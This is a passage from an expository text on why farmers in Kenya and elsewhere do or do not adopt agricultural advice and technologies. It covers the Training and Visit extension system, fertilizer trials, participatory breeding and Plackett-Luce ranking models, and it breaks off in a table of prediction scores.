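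Later work has raised doubts about the 150 percent return for farmers who never planted hybrid. Suri's method assumes that a farmer's general productivity does not affect whether she buys the seed. Suzuki (2024), in *Revisiting Correlated Random Coefficient Model in Technology Adoption*, shows that this assumption fails if farmers want to maximise profit and hybrid costs more to grow. The same percentage gain means more extra maize for a farmer with a big harvest, so she is more likely to cover the cost. In Suzuki's simulations, the method gave wrong returns for farmers who always or never used a new technology and correct ones for those who switched. The near-zero return for switching farmers is therefore more reliable than the 150 percent. Simulations cannot show how far off the Kenyan figure is. The method based on distance also found very high returns, though it needs assumptions of its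 own.

The method is also limited because it treats each farmer's advantage with hybrid maize as fixed. In *The Sahel's Silent Maize Revolution*, Foltz, Aldana and Laris (2016) decided against using it in Mali because new seed varieties kept arriving and changing how much farmers gained from fertilizer. Suri's own results were also clearest after she left out two districts (of 22) where many adults had died between the surveys.

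### Was it sensible to refuse?

Duflo and colleagues did not think low returns explained why farmers in Busia went without fertilizer. Before the trials, fewer than 2 percent of the farmers they interviewed said it was unprofitable, while 79 percent said they did not have the money. Lack of money is an odd explanation, since a farmer could buy a single kilogram for about 30 shillings and most had something to sell at harvest. Almost 98 percent of the farmers who took part in the trials said they would use fertilizer the next season, but only 36 percent did.

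Their explanation is procrastination. A farmer has money in January, after the harvest, but does not need top-dressing fertilizer until April or May. The half-hour walk to the shop seems like something that can wait, so she plans to buy it later, but by the time she needs it she has spent the money. In a later survey of the area, 96 to 98 percent of farmers who used fertilizer had bought it just before applying it.

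To test this, they designed the Savings and Fertilizer Initiative. A field officer visited farmers right after the harvest and offered to sell them fertilizer at the normal price, with free delivery at a time they chose. Farmers had to decide during the visit and could pay in cash or maize. In the first season, 45 percent of the households that received the offer used fertilizer, compared with 34 percent of those that did not. In the second season, the researchers compared several offers.

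| Offer | Households using fertilizer |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Normal price, free delivery, right after harvest | 38% |
| Normal price, free delivery, at a time the farmer had chosen before harvest | 47% |
| Normal price, free delivery, when top dressing was due | 33% |
| Half price, free delivery, when top dressing was due | 41% |

Free delivery saved a farmer less than 5 percent of what she spent on fertilizer, yet offering it early had about as much effect as cutting the price in half later. If farmers had been avoiding fertilizer because it was clearly unprofitable, such a small benefit should not have changed their minds.

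Free delivery might still have changed the minds of farmers who were close to indifferent, as Suri's switching farmers were. The timing of the offers is some evidence against this, because an indifferent farmer should respond to free delivery as much in May as in January. But in the raw figures, the difference between the basic early offer and the late one is small enough to be due to chance. Farmers who chose the timing themselves did clearly better than those who got the late offer, but they had also received an extra visit.

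J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, reports that households did not keep up their higher fertilizer use in later seasons. J-PAL takes this as a sign that farmers had needed help setting money aside and had not lacked information. It could also mean that some farmers tried fertilizer and did not find it worth buying again.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Suri regards the findings from Busia as consistent with her own. In trials there, hybrid seed with a full dose of fertilizer lost money, so farmers were right to refuse the ministry's package. The dispute is mostly about the small dose, which would have earned them a modest profit. In the invented district, this dispute concerns the last 10 of the original 40, the part that remains when farmers turn down a bad package and never hear of anything better. The studies also covered different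 places. Suri's non-users were often far from any seller, while the typical farmer in Busia could walk to one in half an hour.

Broader research suggests that neither account fits every farmer. Suri and Udry drew on 26 randomized trials in ten African countries, along with other studies, and concluded that no single constraint explains why farmers use so little new technology. Easier saving and borrowing raised the use of seed and fertilizer modestly, and only in some places. Different combinations of obstacles hold back different farmers. An adviser who knew only that a farmer was short of cash would not know whether to suggest buying fertilizer at harvest, using less of it or doing without.

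### Bad matches and bad luck

A farmer may lose money on fertilizer because her soil cannot use it or because the season was dry. A soil test could have prevented the first loss, but the second was bad luck that no knowledge of her farm would have prevented. In the formula, *X* can include only what somebody could know at the time of the advice. An adviser who attributes losses from bad luck to unsuitable advice will expect too much from tailoring.

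*Loading the Dice in Favour of the Farmer* (Coe, Njoloma and Sinclair, 2016) cites an estimate that up to 30 percent of soils in sub-Saharan Africa are so degraded that fertilizer brings no immediate gain. Foltz and colleagues cite Marenya and Barrett, who found in Kenya that the return to fertilizer depended on how much organic matter the soil contained. A farmer on poor soil may therefore need to rebuild it with manure or compost before fertilizer is worth buying.

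Soil can also change over short distances. Suri and Udry report that in one Tanzanian district, differences within villages made up almost a third of the variation in several key nutrients, so a recommendation for each village would still not account for much of it. Even in Minnesota, the best dose of fertilizer can vary twofold within a single field. But overall, yields vary far more in Africa. An American maize farm at the 95th percentile gets about three times the yield of one at the 5th percentile. That ratio is about 26 in Tanzania and more than 90 in Uganda. Errors in survey data probably account for some of this spread, but Suri and Udry attribute a substantial share to differences in soil, moisture, temperature and other growing conditions.

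When Coe and colleagues compared Malawian maize fields with and without soil-improving trees, they also measured how much the effect varied between farms. All five practices they studied raised yields on average, by between 11 and 34 percent. But for the four practices with enough farms to show this variation, between 18 and 33 percent of farmers got less maize with the trees than without, while between 9 and 26 percent gained more than two tonnes a hectare.

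Some of the losses must have been bad luck or measurement error, since the researchers weighed the maize from only one six-metre square in each field. Others had causes that an adviser could have asked about. The tree gliricidia did better at lower altitudes. It added about 1.3 tonnes where farmers fertilized neither field, although there were only nine such farms. Where they fertilized only the field without trees, the average difference was close to zero. The trees raised yields about as much as the fertilizer did, so their value to a farmer depended on whether she would otherwise have bought some. Much of the variation remained unexplained, and Coe and colleagues want advisers to tell farmers plainly about the risk.

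In the Busia trials, Duflo and colleagues ranked fertilized and unfertilized plots separately by income after the cost of fertilizer, then compared the two rankings. In roughly the bottom 13 percent, fertilized plots earned less than unfertilized plots at the same rank, and above that they earned more. This suggests that fertilizer was wrong for some farms or in some seasons, but the researchers could not tell which. The result does not mean that 13 percent of farmers lost money, because a farm could hold a different place in each ranking.

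An adviser can sometimes reduce the risk by changing when farmers apply fertilizer. Farmers who used a whole teaspoon had large losses when the rains failed or came late. A farmer who waits until she sees that the maize has germinated, then applies half a teaspoon, avoids much of this loss because she does not spend the money in seasons when the crop fails early. Every farmer gets the same advice, but whether she applies the fertilizer depends on the season.

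The size of a possible loss matters as well as how often it happens. The full package in the invented district earned farmers with cash 100 on average. Suppose it earned 190 in three years out of four and lost 170 in the fourth. A farmer with savings of 500 can accept that, but one with savings of 100 might have to sell a goat or go hungry after the first bad year. Suri and Udry note that a bad harvest can threaten a poor family's health or lives, and that farmers who cannot insure themselves may prefer methods that earn less and vary less. Duflo and colleagues doubted that risk explained why farmers avoided even small amounts of fertilizer, since using it barely increased the spread of incomes between plots. The full package puts more money at risk, so the farmer with savings of 100 has good reason to choose the small dose, even though she can afford the package.

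## How the Training and Visit system delivered advice and lost feedback

Researchers can correct unsuitable advice only if they learn how it worked on farms. The designers of the World Bank's Training and Visit system wanted agents to deliver advice to farmers and bring farmers' problems back to researchers. In Kenya, perhaps the most closely studied case, few farmers saw an agent regularly and researchers heard little from farmers.

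### The plan

*Agricultural Extension: The Kenya Experience* (Gautam 2000), an evaluation for the World Bank, describes how the system was meant to work in Kenya. Every month, research scientists would meet the extension service's specialists and bring them up to date. Every two weeks, the specialists would spend a full day teaching field agents the *messages* for the coming fortnight, short instructions on matters such as how far apart to plant maize and when to weed it. Each agent would divide between 400 and 800 farm families into eight groups, then visit four groups one week and four the next. In each group he would work mainly with five to ten contact farmers, demonstrating that fortnight's practices while other farmers watched. The contact farmers would then pass the messages on. The agent would report any farmers' problems he could not solve to the specialists, who would raise them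 with the researchers.

About one farmer in ten was to be a contact farmer, so each would have to inform about nine other families.

The plan responded to justified complaints. Before 1982, Kenya had several uncoordinated extension projects, each with its own donor. Junior staff had little training, often travelled on foot, and mostly visited the more progressive farmers, who made up about a tenth of smallholders. Anderson and Feder add that governments often give agents other jobs, such as collecting statistics or handling loan paperwork, which supervisors can check more easily than teaching. The new system ruled out most of these jobs, and its timetable showed supervisors where each agent should be each day. The first messages were simple and cheap to follow. The planners assumed that following them would raise farmers' incomes, so that farmers could then afford costlier inputs.

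The system also suited the World Bank as a lender. Anderson and Feder point out that extension projects are easy to design, since they often involve only one ministry, and that a national project can absorb a large budget. Kenya tried the system in two districts in 1982. By 1985 it was operating in 30 of the country's 41 districts, and those 30 contained about 90 percent of the arable land.

### What the surveys found in Kenya

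World Bank staff could learn little about the system by visiting farms. Gautam describes motorcades of three to five vehicles visiting successful farmers, most of whom kept a diary for dignitaries to sign. In one district that received money from both the Bank and another donor, officials privately told local colleagues that they did not know which programme to praise.

The evaluation therefore relied mainly on surveys. Researchers had interviewed households in 1982, just before the system began, and some of them again in 1990. In 1997 a Kenyan university institute went back to as many of these households as it could find. The Bank used the institute so that farmers would not connect the survey with the Bank or the extension service.

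Only 7 percent of contact farmers met an agent at least once a month in their own field or a neighbour's. Among all farmers, 2 percent did, compared with the 20 to 30 percent the plan implied. The share was also about 2 percent in 1990, so the budget problems of the following years cannot fully explain the low rate.

*The Impact of T&V Extension in Africa* (Bindlish and Evenson, 1997) reports a more favourable result from the 1990 survey, in which 48 percent of farmers had received advice since the system began, compared with 6 percent before. Both results can be true because the system reached many new farmers but saw very few of them regularly. A farmer who had spoken to an agent once in several years would count towards the 48 percent.

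In 1996 the World Bank suspended its payments to the project for almost a year. According to the Bank's summary of the evaluation (1999), the lack of funds seriously disrupted field work. Yet 60 percent of contact farmers and 88 percent of other farmers noticed no change in the service. Gautam thinks the most likely reason is that agents had rarely visited them even before the suspension.

Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture objected that a year was too short for farmers to notice much, and that other projects or government money might have kept the service going. If so, the suspension is weaker evidence of how often agents normally visited. The ministry also questioned comparisons based on farmers' memories of conditions 10 to 15 years earlier. This criticism is fair for some of the survey's findings, since more than 72 percent of farmers thought their productivity had fallen over that period,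 while Gautam's calculations from the surveys showed an average increase of 28 percent. But the figures of 7 and 2 percent describe how often farmers were meeting agents at the time, so they do not depend on those memories.

### Old messages

Agents soon ran out of new things to teach. Recommendations for most farming practices stayed nearly the same for 15 years, so agents repeated advice that many farmers already followed. Most of the specialists who had cut back on training sessions told Gautam's team in a survey that there was "nothing new to say". The plan called for 26 visits a year, but the typical farmer who wanted visits asked for three.

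Farmers wanted advice on harder questions, such as which fertilizer to use, how much to apply and how to control a pest. Twice as many needed information on complex practices as on simple ones. But when farmers in the survey said which of the agents' messages were most applicable, the proportions were reversed. Complex advice often depends on the particular field, which is a good reason to pay for an agent to visit. Simple messages can go out by radio, and many agents returned to giving them at *barazas*, the public meetings that local chiefs called. Gautam considers the return to *barazas* a sensible response, although the system was supposed to replace them.

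Asking farmers whether the advice was useful did not reveal the problem. About 86 percent approved of the meetings and messages they received, but only about 40 percent had applied the recommendations. Among contact farmers, 51 percent had not applied them. Farmers seem to have thought the advice was good in general but not meant for them. An AI developer who relies on users' ratings of an answer could be misled in the same way.

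### Weak links between farmers

The system depended on contact farmers passing the messages on, but only 31 percent of other farmers knew of a contact farmer in their neighbourhood. Of those who did, 58 percent had ever received advice from one, so fewer than one in five of the farmers who were supposed to learn from a contact farmer had ever done so. These farmers seemed willing to talk about farming, since most of those who had received advice from contact farmers also discussed agriculture with other farmers.

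Extension staff usually picked the contact farmers themselves, which was part of the problem. Staff in one district told the evaluators that farmers disliked going to the same person's home every time, and that farmers who were left out thought the service was for a few well-to-do people.

Agents in Kenya, as elsewhere, favoured better-off farmers, who could pay for the inputs and would probably adopt the new methods sooner. Poorer farmers wanted cheaper methods, help with marketing, and advice on crops other than maize and coffee, but most demonstration plots showed maize grown with expensive inputs.

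The system corrected some earlier biases by expanding into neglected areas, where it reached more women, small farms and places far from a road. However, educated farmers were more likely to become contact farmers, and there was weaker evidence that women were less likely to. The ministry also assigned more agents to the more productive districts, where yields had largely stopped rising, than to poorer districts, which were catching up.

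### Why researchers heard so little

As in most public services, supervisors counted visits and training sessions instead of judging the quality of the meetings, and farmers had no say in how the service evaluated its agents. An agent had little to gain from reporting that a message was useless, and doing so would have meant criticising the people who gave him his instructions.

Even conscientious agents struggled to get a problem to the right person. The government separated the national research institute from the ministry, which broke the link between research and extension until the institute and the ministry signed an agreement in 1993. In 1997, most agents and specialists still said they met researchers too rarely. Several regional research centres heard so little from farmers through the extension service that they asked them about their problems directly. District staff complained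 that research rarely addressed farmers' needs. In one district, they said, researchers had chosen only one site, although farmers' needs varied widely across its 14 divisions.

Some useful work did not fit the system. Kenya had run a soil conservation programme since 1974, but the government dropped it when adopting Training and Visit. Controlling erosion often requires neighbours to act together, and agents could not turn this work into simple messages or demonstrate it on a small plot. The government brought the programme back in 1988 as a separate branch.

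### The cost

Anderson and Feder estimate that Training and Visit cost 25 to 40 percent more than the systems it replaced. In Kenya, annual spending per farm household rose from $3.92 in 1982 to $13.29 in 1996–97, in constant 1991 dollars. The first figure covers only the districts in the study and the second covers the whole country, though Gautam found little difference between the study districts and the country in the later period. The number of field agents for crops roughly doubled, from 3,328 to about 6,840. Gautam attributes this increase to government hiring policy, but even the larger staff was smaller than the system's own standards required.

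Salaries took up about 80 percent of the operating budget, leaving little money to get agents to the farms. Towards the end, the World Bank project was paying 90 percent of operating costs other than salaries. Farmers said they would pay an average of 346 shillings a year for the service, while the government was spending about 876 per farm family. Other countries could not afford the system either, which was the main reason they dropped it.

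### The dispute over returns

Bindlish and Evenson found a return of more than 100 percent on additional spending on extension in Kenya in 1990, compared with 28 percent for the older system in 1981–82. Bindlish worked in the World Bank's technical department for Africa, and the Bank first published the results in 1993. They strengthened the case for spreading the Training and Visit system quickly to other African countries.

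They compared farms in areas with different numbers of extension agents per farmer. After allowing for differences in land, labour, other inputs, weather and the farmers themselves, they found that farms in areas with more agents per farmer produced more, and they attributed this difference to extension.

The comparison can go wrong if a ministry sends more agents to places that are already productive. Suppose a fertile region has ten agents for every 10,000 farms and a yield of 3 tonnes a hectare, while a dry region has five agents and a yield of 1.5 tonnes. Each extra agent appears to add 0.3 tonnes a hectare. But within each region, areas with more agents may yield no more than areas with fewer. The apparent benefit then comes from the soil and the rain, with no sign that the agents raised yields.

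Bindlish and Evenson ran a statistical test for this danger and found no sign that it had inflated their estimate, though they conceded that it might have.

Gautam and Anderson reanalyzed the 1990 data in *Reconsidering the evidence on returns to T&V extension in Kenya*. They corrected several of Bindlish and Evenson's measurement and data-processing errors, which made the high return less robust. When they also allowed for regional differences, so that the estimate relied on comparing farms within the same region, they could no longer establish a positive return. In their 1997 article, Bindlish and Evenson thanked Gautam for finding an error in the number of agents per farmer, but said that correcting it did not substantially change their economic conclusions.

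Failing to find a return does not prove that there was none. If the number of agents varies mostly between regions, a comparison within regions has little variation to use and can miss a real effect. Such a comparison also misses any benefit that extension brought equally to a whole region. Gautam and Anderson could not determine what caused the strong regional differences, and they concluded that the data did not rule out that the system had no effect.

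For the later evaluation, Gautam used all three surveys to follow the same places over time. This removed the effect of lasting differences in soil and climate, but the result still depended on how he set up the comparison.

| What the researchers compared | Apparent effect of extension | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Farms in areas with more or fewer agents, 1990 | Strongly positive | The ministry may have favoured productive areas |
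| The same farms, allowing for regional differences | No clear effect | May hide a benefit shared by a whole region |
| Changes in the same places over time | Negative | Poorer areas were catching up and had fewer agents |
| Changes over time, allowing for starting yields | No clear effect | Cannot separate out the benefits of extension before 1982 |

The negative result is no more believable than the strongly positive one. Poorer areas had more room to improve, so their yields would probably have grown faster whatever the agents did. Once Gautam allowed for each area's starting yield, he found no significant effect.

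The return of more than 100 percent is therefore unreliable, but nobody can tell from these surveys whether the system did some good or none. The government had introduced it across most of the country's farmland within three years, leaving no comparable districts without it. If the ministry had chosen the first districts at random and waited a few years before adding the rest, researchers could have measured the effect much more directly.

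### Did farmers simply need to hear the advice?

One of Gautam's findings seems to support the system's basic idea. More than 80 percent of farmers who knew about a recommended practice had adopted it, even when it was complex. Gautam concludes that lack of information was the main obstacle to adoption, ahead of shortages of cash or labour. If so, the advice was mostly sound, and Kenya needed a service that reached more farmers.

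Bindlish and Evenson's figures from 1990 are less encouraging. The last column of the table shows the share of farmers who had adopted each practice divided by the share who knew of it.

| Practice | Knew of it | Adopted it | Adopters as a share of those who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting dates | 79% | 76% | 96% |
| Plant spacing | 76% | 71% | 93% |
| Improved varieties | 80% | 74% | 93% |
| Fertilizer at planting | 100% | 63% | 63% |
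| Controlling stalk borer, a maize pest | 22% | 11% | 50% |
| Top dressing with fertilizer | 33% | 10% | 30% |
| Chemicals to protect plants | 12% | 10% | 83% |

Most farmers who knew the advice on spacing and planting dates followed it, and neither practice requires buying anything. But less than a third of those who knew about top dressing had adopted it. The 1997 figure of over 80 percent probably includes farmers who had tried a practice and then dropped it, because Gautam reports that almost none were still following the complex recommendations. Farmers are also more likely to learn about a practice that suits them, so telling the rest would not necessarily persuade 80 percent of them. Better publicity would not have made the ministry's full package of seed and fertilizer profitable either, since it lost money for the average farmer in the Busia trials.

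The system did better in some places than in Kenya. In Burkina Faso, annual spending per farm household fell from $10.27 to $7.25 after the government introduced Training and Visit and cut the number of agents. Bindlish and Evenson estimated that members of the contact groups had crop yields 29 percent above average. Members tended to be younger, full-time farmers with more land, so some of the difference may be due to who joined. Bindlish and Evenson tried to correct for this, but they had no survey from before the system began.

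### When uniform advice works

Kenya's biggest extension success came before Training and Visit. In 1965 the older service began promoting hybrid maize nationwide with demonstrations and field days, and by 1977, even among smallholders, half were growing it. The agents were no better trained than the ones the World Bank later criticised, but they had something new to offer. A farmer could see the crop at a demonstration, buy the seed and try it on a small part of her land. The message was also short enough for neighbours to pass on accurately. Hybrid maize was not profitable on every farm, as Suri's later work showed, but it was profitable on enough of them to spread quickly.

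The irrigated areas of the Green Revolution were even better suited to uniform advice. Irrigation made farmers less dependent on rain, so fewer of them lost their fertilizer money to a dry spell. In parts of India, the government also subsidised fertilizer and bought grain at a guaranteed price, which reduced the differences in cost and income between farms. The same seed and roughly the same amount of fertilizer could then be profitable for most farmers in a district, including many with little land.

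Even there, an extension service can contribute most while the technology is new. Anderson and Feder cite a study in Haryana, a heavily irrigated Indian state, which found that Training and Visit had raised yields three years after it began. A study in Pakistan, where most farmland is also irrigated, found no significant effect over a longer period. The two studies differ in other ways besides timing, but their results fit what Gautam found in Kenya. Farmers in places that had more agents in 1982 were still more likely to know and use the recommended practices in 1997, while the number of agents in later years made no clear difference.

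Even irrigated farms need different advice on some decisions. Insects can damage one rice field and leave the next almost untouched, so a fixed date for spraying will be wrong for many farmers. Farmer field schools teach farmers to inspect their own crop before deciding what to do. Extension services first set up these schools for irrigated-rice farmers in Asia.

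## How farmers took part in diagnosis, breeding and variety trials

Under Training and Visit, researchers relied on extension agents to report farmers' problems, and heard very little. By then, other researchers were going to the farms themselves. At first they asked farmers what was wrong before deciding what to study. Later they had farmers test new crops and choose among them.

### Diagnosis before research

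*Farming systems research* looks at a whole farm, including its animals, labour, cash and food needs, instead of one crop at a time. *Agricultural Research for Resource-Poor Farmers* (Chambers and Ghildyal, 1985) describes several versions. At the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT), an agronomist and an economist toured an area together to learn how farmers grew a particular crop and why. They sorted the farmers into *recommendation domains*, groups that could use more or less the same advice, and then tried a few promising changes on farms. In Guatemala, Hildebrand sent out five agricultural scientists and five social scientists to interview farmers in pairs, with one scientist from each field. They changed partners every day for five days, argued over their findings each evening, and then wrote down what was worth testing.

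With these methods, researchers had to find out about a farmer's labour and cash before designing an experiment. They still made a general recommendation, but for a smaller and more uniform group. The name also covered work in which scientists developed a farming system on a research station and then took it to farmers. Chambers and Ghildyal considered this the old approach under a new name.

*Farmer back to farmer* (Rhoades and Booth, 1982) proposed a model that came out of potato storage work at the International Potato Center in Peru, where scientists had failed for 25 years to produce a store that farmers wanted. An anthropologist spent time with farm families and then brought the biologists to meet them. One biologist admitted that his group "hadn't even really talked to a farmer" about the problem. The biologists had counted shrivelled and spoiled potatoes as losses, but farmers had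 uses for them. The farmers were bothered instead by sprouting in the potatoes they stored for seed.

Once they had agreed on the problem, the scientists tested storage in diffuse daylight at the research station, because they already knew that such light slows sprouting. Meanwhile, they worked out with farmers how to let light into stores built from local materials and attached to ordinary houses. Farmers tried the stores at home, suggested changes and decided whether to keep them. Many kept them and continued to alter the design. Crane (2014) writes in *Bringing science and technology studies into agricultural anthropology* that the model started from farmers' practices and used them as the final measure of an innovation's value.

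Chambers and Ghildyal turned such cases into a general argument, which became known as "farmer first". They used the term *transfer of technology* for the usual procedure, in which scientists set the priorities and extension agents pass on the results. When poor farmers did not adopt a new technology, Chambers and Ghildyal blamed the technology rather than the farmers' ignorance, which scientists had tended to blame. They argued that the technology suited the research stations where scientists had developed it. A station typically has flat land, deep soil, reliable water and as much labour and fertilizer as it needs. Rich farms have similar conditions, but a poor family lacks most of these advantages, and it pays more for inputs and gets less for its crops than a rich neighbour does.

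Chambers and Ghildyal thought Training and Visit left this procedure intact, because the farmers whom the technology did not suit rarely came to meetings to complain. Both wanted scientists to begin by learning from poor families, experiment on those families' farms, and judge their own success by whether new practices spread among the poor. Scientists would consult stations and laboratories on questions that needed controlled conditions. This was a lot to ask of scientists, because their careers depended on clean experiments.

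Chambers and Ghildyal supported their explanation more with cases than with measurements. Later evidence from Kenya suggests that poor information, procrastination and distance from suppliers also kept farmers from adopting profitable innovations. But a scientist who assumes that farmers don't adopt an innovation because they are ignorant has no reason to look for other causes.

### Choosing among finished varieties

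In *participatory variety selection*, farmers try finished or nearly finished varieties on their own land and decide which to keep. Joshi and Witcombe's *Farmer Participatory Approaches for Varietal Improvement* explains how a development project did this with rice in the Indian states of Gujarat, Rajasthan and Madhya Pradesh.

Project staff first asked farmers what they grew and what they wanted from a variety. The local rice varieties all ripened early and were of medium height or tall, which helped them in weedy, drought-prone fields and gave more straw. In 1992 the project tested five varieties that were officially recommended in the region and easy to obtain. The season was dry, and the four short varieties produced little or no grain. Farmers liked the fifth, a tall variety released in 1955.

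The staff then searched more widely and found 15 suitable varieties that had already been released somewhere in India. This took many personal visits, because up-to-date published information was hard to find. In the 1993 trials, each farmer received one variety at random and grew it next to the local rice, without changing any other practice. A researcher and the farmer chose the plot together, so that one variety did not end up at the top of a slope and the other at the bottom. Before harvest, the farmers walked round each other's fields together and compared all the varieties. Nearly all of them thought a variety called Kalinga III yielded more than their own rice and ripened earlier. They ranked GR-3, the officially recommended variety, last.

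The project was ready to act on these opinions, but the committees that release varieties in each state wanted yield data. Without a release, Kalinga III could not qualify for subsidies or official promotion, so in 1994 the project compared harvests on 58 farms. Kalinga III averaged 1,521 kilograms a hectare, 46 percent more than the local rice at 1,042. It did at least as well as the local rice on 44 of the farms. Individual figures were rough, because farmers weighed their own harvests and staff estimated each plot's area from the amount of seed sown.

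In the later stages of testing, the project also sold seed to farmers at commercial prices, because people may praise something they got for free. Farmers in more than 20 villages bought 3.5 tonnes of Kalinga III in 1994 and would have bought more. *Farmer Participatory Crop Improvement. II. Participatory Varietal Selection* (1996) concludes that governments should release varieties more liberally and make seed of new ones easier to get.

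In Rwanda, scientists invited local bean experts, mostly women, to a research station to pick varieties for their home plots. According to *Rethinking the farmer's role in plant breeding*, the experts' choices often yielded more on farms than the breeders' choices, and farmers kept growing them for longer. The experts had treated yield at the station as only one clue to how a bean would grow in the poorer soil at home.

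### Breeding barley in Syria

In *participatory breeding*, farmers usually select before varieties are finished, among plants whose offspring still vary, so their choices affect which varieties are created. Joshi and Witcombe note that this takes more time and money than having farmers choose among finished varieties.

Ceccarelli, Grando and colleagues (2000), in *A methodological study on participatory barley breeding I. Selection phase*, tested whether farmers could select barley for breeding. They planted 208 kinds of barley, some genetically fixed and some still variable, at two research stations and on nine farms in Syria. After planting, the farmers managed the crop themselves. A breeder chose the best entries at all eleven sites, and each farmer chose the best on their own farm and at both stations.

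The design separates two reasons farmers might choose barley well on their own farms. They might know what to look for, or they might simply be seeing the crop where it has to grow. If only the place mattered, a breeder who visited the farms would have done equally well.

Farmers had no trouble with the large number of barley entries and devised their own ways of scoring them. In their own fields they kept about a tenth as many as the breeder did, and at the stations about half as many. The entries they chose yielded as much as the breeder's, and in one case significantly more. Farmers were better at finding the barley that yielded most on farms when they selected on their own land than when they selected at the stations. On their own land, they were also better at this than the breeder was in either place. The breeder seemed to do better at the station with high rainfall, and the farmers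 under harsher conditions.

These results come from nine farms and one round of selection. Keeping fewer entries may also have helped the farmers, since it let them leave out more of the mediocre ones. But the farmers' choices on their own farms differed more from one another than the breeder's did. A programme that kept only barley suited to every site would have discarded some of these choices.

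Ceccarelli, Grando and colleagues report in *Farmer participation in barley breeding in Syria, Morocco and Tunisia* that breeders and farmers picked many of the same entries in Morocco but very few of the same ones in Syria and Tunisia. Yield mattered most to farmers in all three countries, but they also looked at the amount and colour of the straw, because barley feeds their animals. Farmers almost entirely ignored disease resistance, which breeders look for. A disease that strikes only in some years may be absent in the season when a farmer chooses, which is a good reason to keep a breeder involved.

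### Mother and baby trials in Malawi

In the 1990s Malawi recommended the same amount of fertilizer for hybrid maize throughout the country, 92 kilograms of nitrogen a hectare. Farmers who used fertilizer at all often applied about 10 kilograms. *Farmer and Researcher Partnerships in Malawi* (Snapp, Kanyama-Phiri and colleagues, 2002) describes a search for cheaper ways to feed the soil, mainly by growing maize with legumes, whose leaves and stems add nitrogen. The scientists wanted both exact measurements and farmers' opinions under ordinary management, which a single trial could not easily provide.

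The researchers therefore ran two kinds of trial side by side. In the middle of a village, they managed a *mother trial* of many options, each repeated on several plots. Around it, farmers managed *baby trials* on their own land, each with up to three of the options and a plot of ordinary maize for comparison. One of the farmers came up with the names. The researchers asked for volunteers to host trials at village meetings, and stressed that the hosts should include poor households and households headed by women. Farmers heard about the options and chose which to test. Staff visited every month and measured the harvests, and farmers rated what they had grown.

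*Sustainable soil management options for Malawi* (Snapp, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2002) reports farmers' ratings from three of the areas, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (favourable). The table shows them alongside the value of the harvest in the baby trials, minus the cost of seed. Tephrosia is a shrub that farmers dig into the soil as manure.

| Option | Net benefit over two years, per hectare | Farmers' rating |
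|---|---|---|
| Groundnut or soybean with pigeonpea, then maize | $723 | 3.2 |
| Maize with pigeonpea | $508 | 2.7 |
| Maize with tephrosia | $406 | 1.8 |
| Maize alone | $354 | 1.0 |

Farmers and economists agreed on this ranking, but they disagreed about mucuna, a vigorous climbing legume. The researchers had too little seed to grow it outside the mother trials, where a rotation of mucuna and maize earned between $282 and $333, compared with $342 for maize alone. Farmers who saw how densely it grew still asked for seed, and by the third year they were demanding it for their own plots. Mucuna smothers weeds, and the economic calculation left out the labour of weeding. The scientists were studying soil fertility and paid little attention to weeds until farmers kept mentioning them.

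Yields in the baby trials were sometimes about 30 percent higher than in the mother trials. Many farmers planted before the extension staff planted the mother trial, which may explain some of the difference. CIMMYT adopted the design in 2000 and ran more than a thousand such trials in six African countries. It still uses the design in southern Zambia, where farmers are testing maize in rotation with fodder legumes.

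### Three varieties on each farm

These methods all need staff who visit often, which limits how many farmers can take part. *Tricot*, short for "triadic comparisons of technologies", gives each farmer a task she can do almost alone. Researchers choose a pool of perhaps ten or more varieties and give each farmer a random three. She plants them side by side, watches them through the season and says which did best and which did worst. She does not have to weigh anything or fill in a long form. The researchers then combine everyone's rankings, add weather and soil data for each farm's location and planting date, and report the results back.

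van Etten, de Sousa and colleagues (2019), in *Crop variety management for climate adaptation supported by citizen science*, analysed 12,409 plots grown in this way between 2012 and 2016. There were 842 of common bean in Nicaragua, 1,090 of durum wheat in Ethiopia and 10,477 of bread wheat in India. The Ethiopian farmers each received four varieties instead of three.

No farmer grew every variety, so the researchers needed a way to combine thousands of partial rankings. They used the *Plackett-Luce model*, which gives each variety a positive number called its *worth*, α. The chance that variety *i* comes first in a set of *n* is its worth divided by the sum of all the worths in the set:

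P(*i* is first) = αᵢ / (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ)

With only two varieties, this becomes the *Bradley-Terry model*, which AI developers also use to learn from people's choices between two answers:

P(*i* beats *j*) = αᵢ / (αᵢ + αⱼ)

Suppose 100 farmers each grow varieties A, B and C, and 50 of them rank A first, 30 rank B first and 20 rank C first. If we use only the first places, to keep the arithmetic simple, the worths are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance that the next farmer prefers A to B is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or about 63 percent. The chance that she ranks them A, B, C is the chance that A comes first, 0.5, multiplied by the chance that B then beats C, 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) or 0.6, which gives 30 percent. With real data, a computer looks for the worths that make all the observed rankings, including second and third places, as probable as possible.

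Based on these figures, an extension service would recommend A to everyone. But suppose 60 of the farms had cool nights and 40 had warm ones.

| Farms | A first | B first | C first | Worths of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool nights (60) | 45 | 6 | 9 | 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 |
| Warm nights (40) | 5 | 24 | 11 | 0.125, 0.60, 0.275 |
| All (100) | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |

But on farms with warm nights, B beats A about 83 percent of the time. If everyone plants A, 50 farmers have the variety they would rank first. That number rises to 69 if the farmers with warm nights plant B instead.

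A *Plackett-Luce tree* can show that night temperature matters even if researchers did not know this in advance. It searches the recorded variables for one that divides the farms into groups with clearly different worths, splits the data there, and repeats the search within each group. It can use only recorded variables. If A did badly because some farmers could not afford to weed, and nobody had noted who weeded, those farmers would stay mixed in with the rest.

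The model assumes that the odds of a farmer ranking one variety above another stay the same whatever else is in the package. Researchers can therefore compare B with D even if no farmer grew both, as long as other comparisons connect them. The assumption can fail when varieties are very alike. If A and B are equally good and researchers add a near-copy of B, the model gives each of the three a one-in-three chance of coming first. But farmers would probably still put A first about half the time, because the copy would mostly take first place from B.

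### What the rankings predicted

Van Etten and colleagues tested whether the rankings contained real information by repeatedly fitting their models to nine-tenths of the data and predicting the remaining tenth. They scored the predictions using pseudo-R², where 0 means no predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction.

| Information used | Nicaragua, beans | Ethiopia, durum wheat | India, bread wheat |
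|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings alone | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
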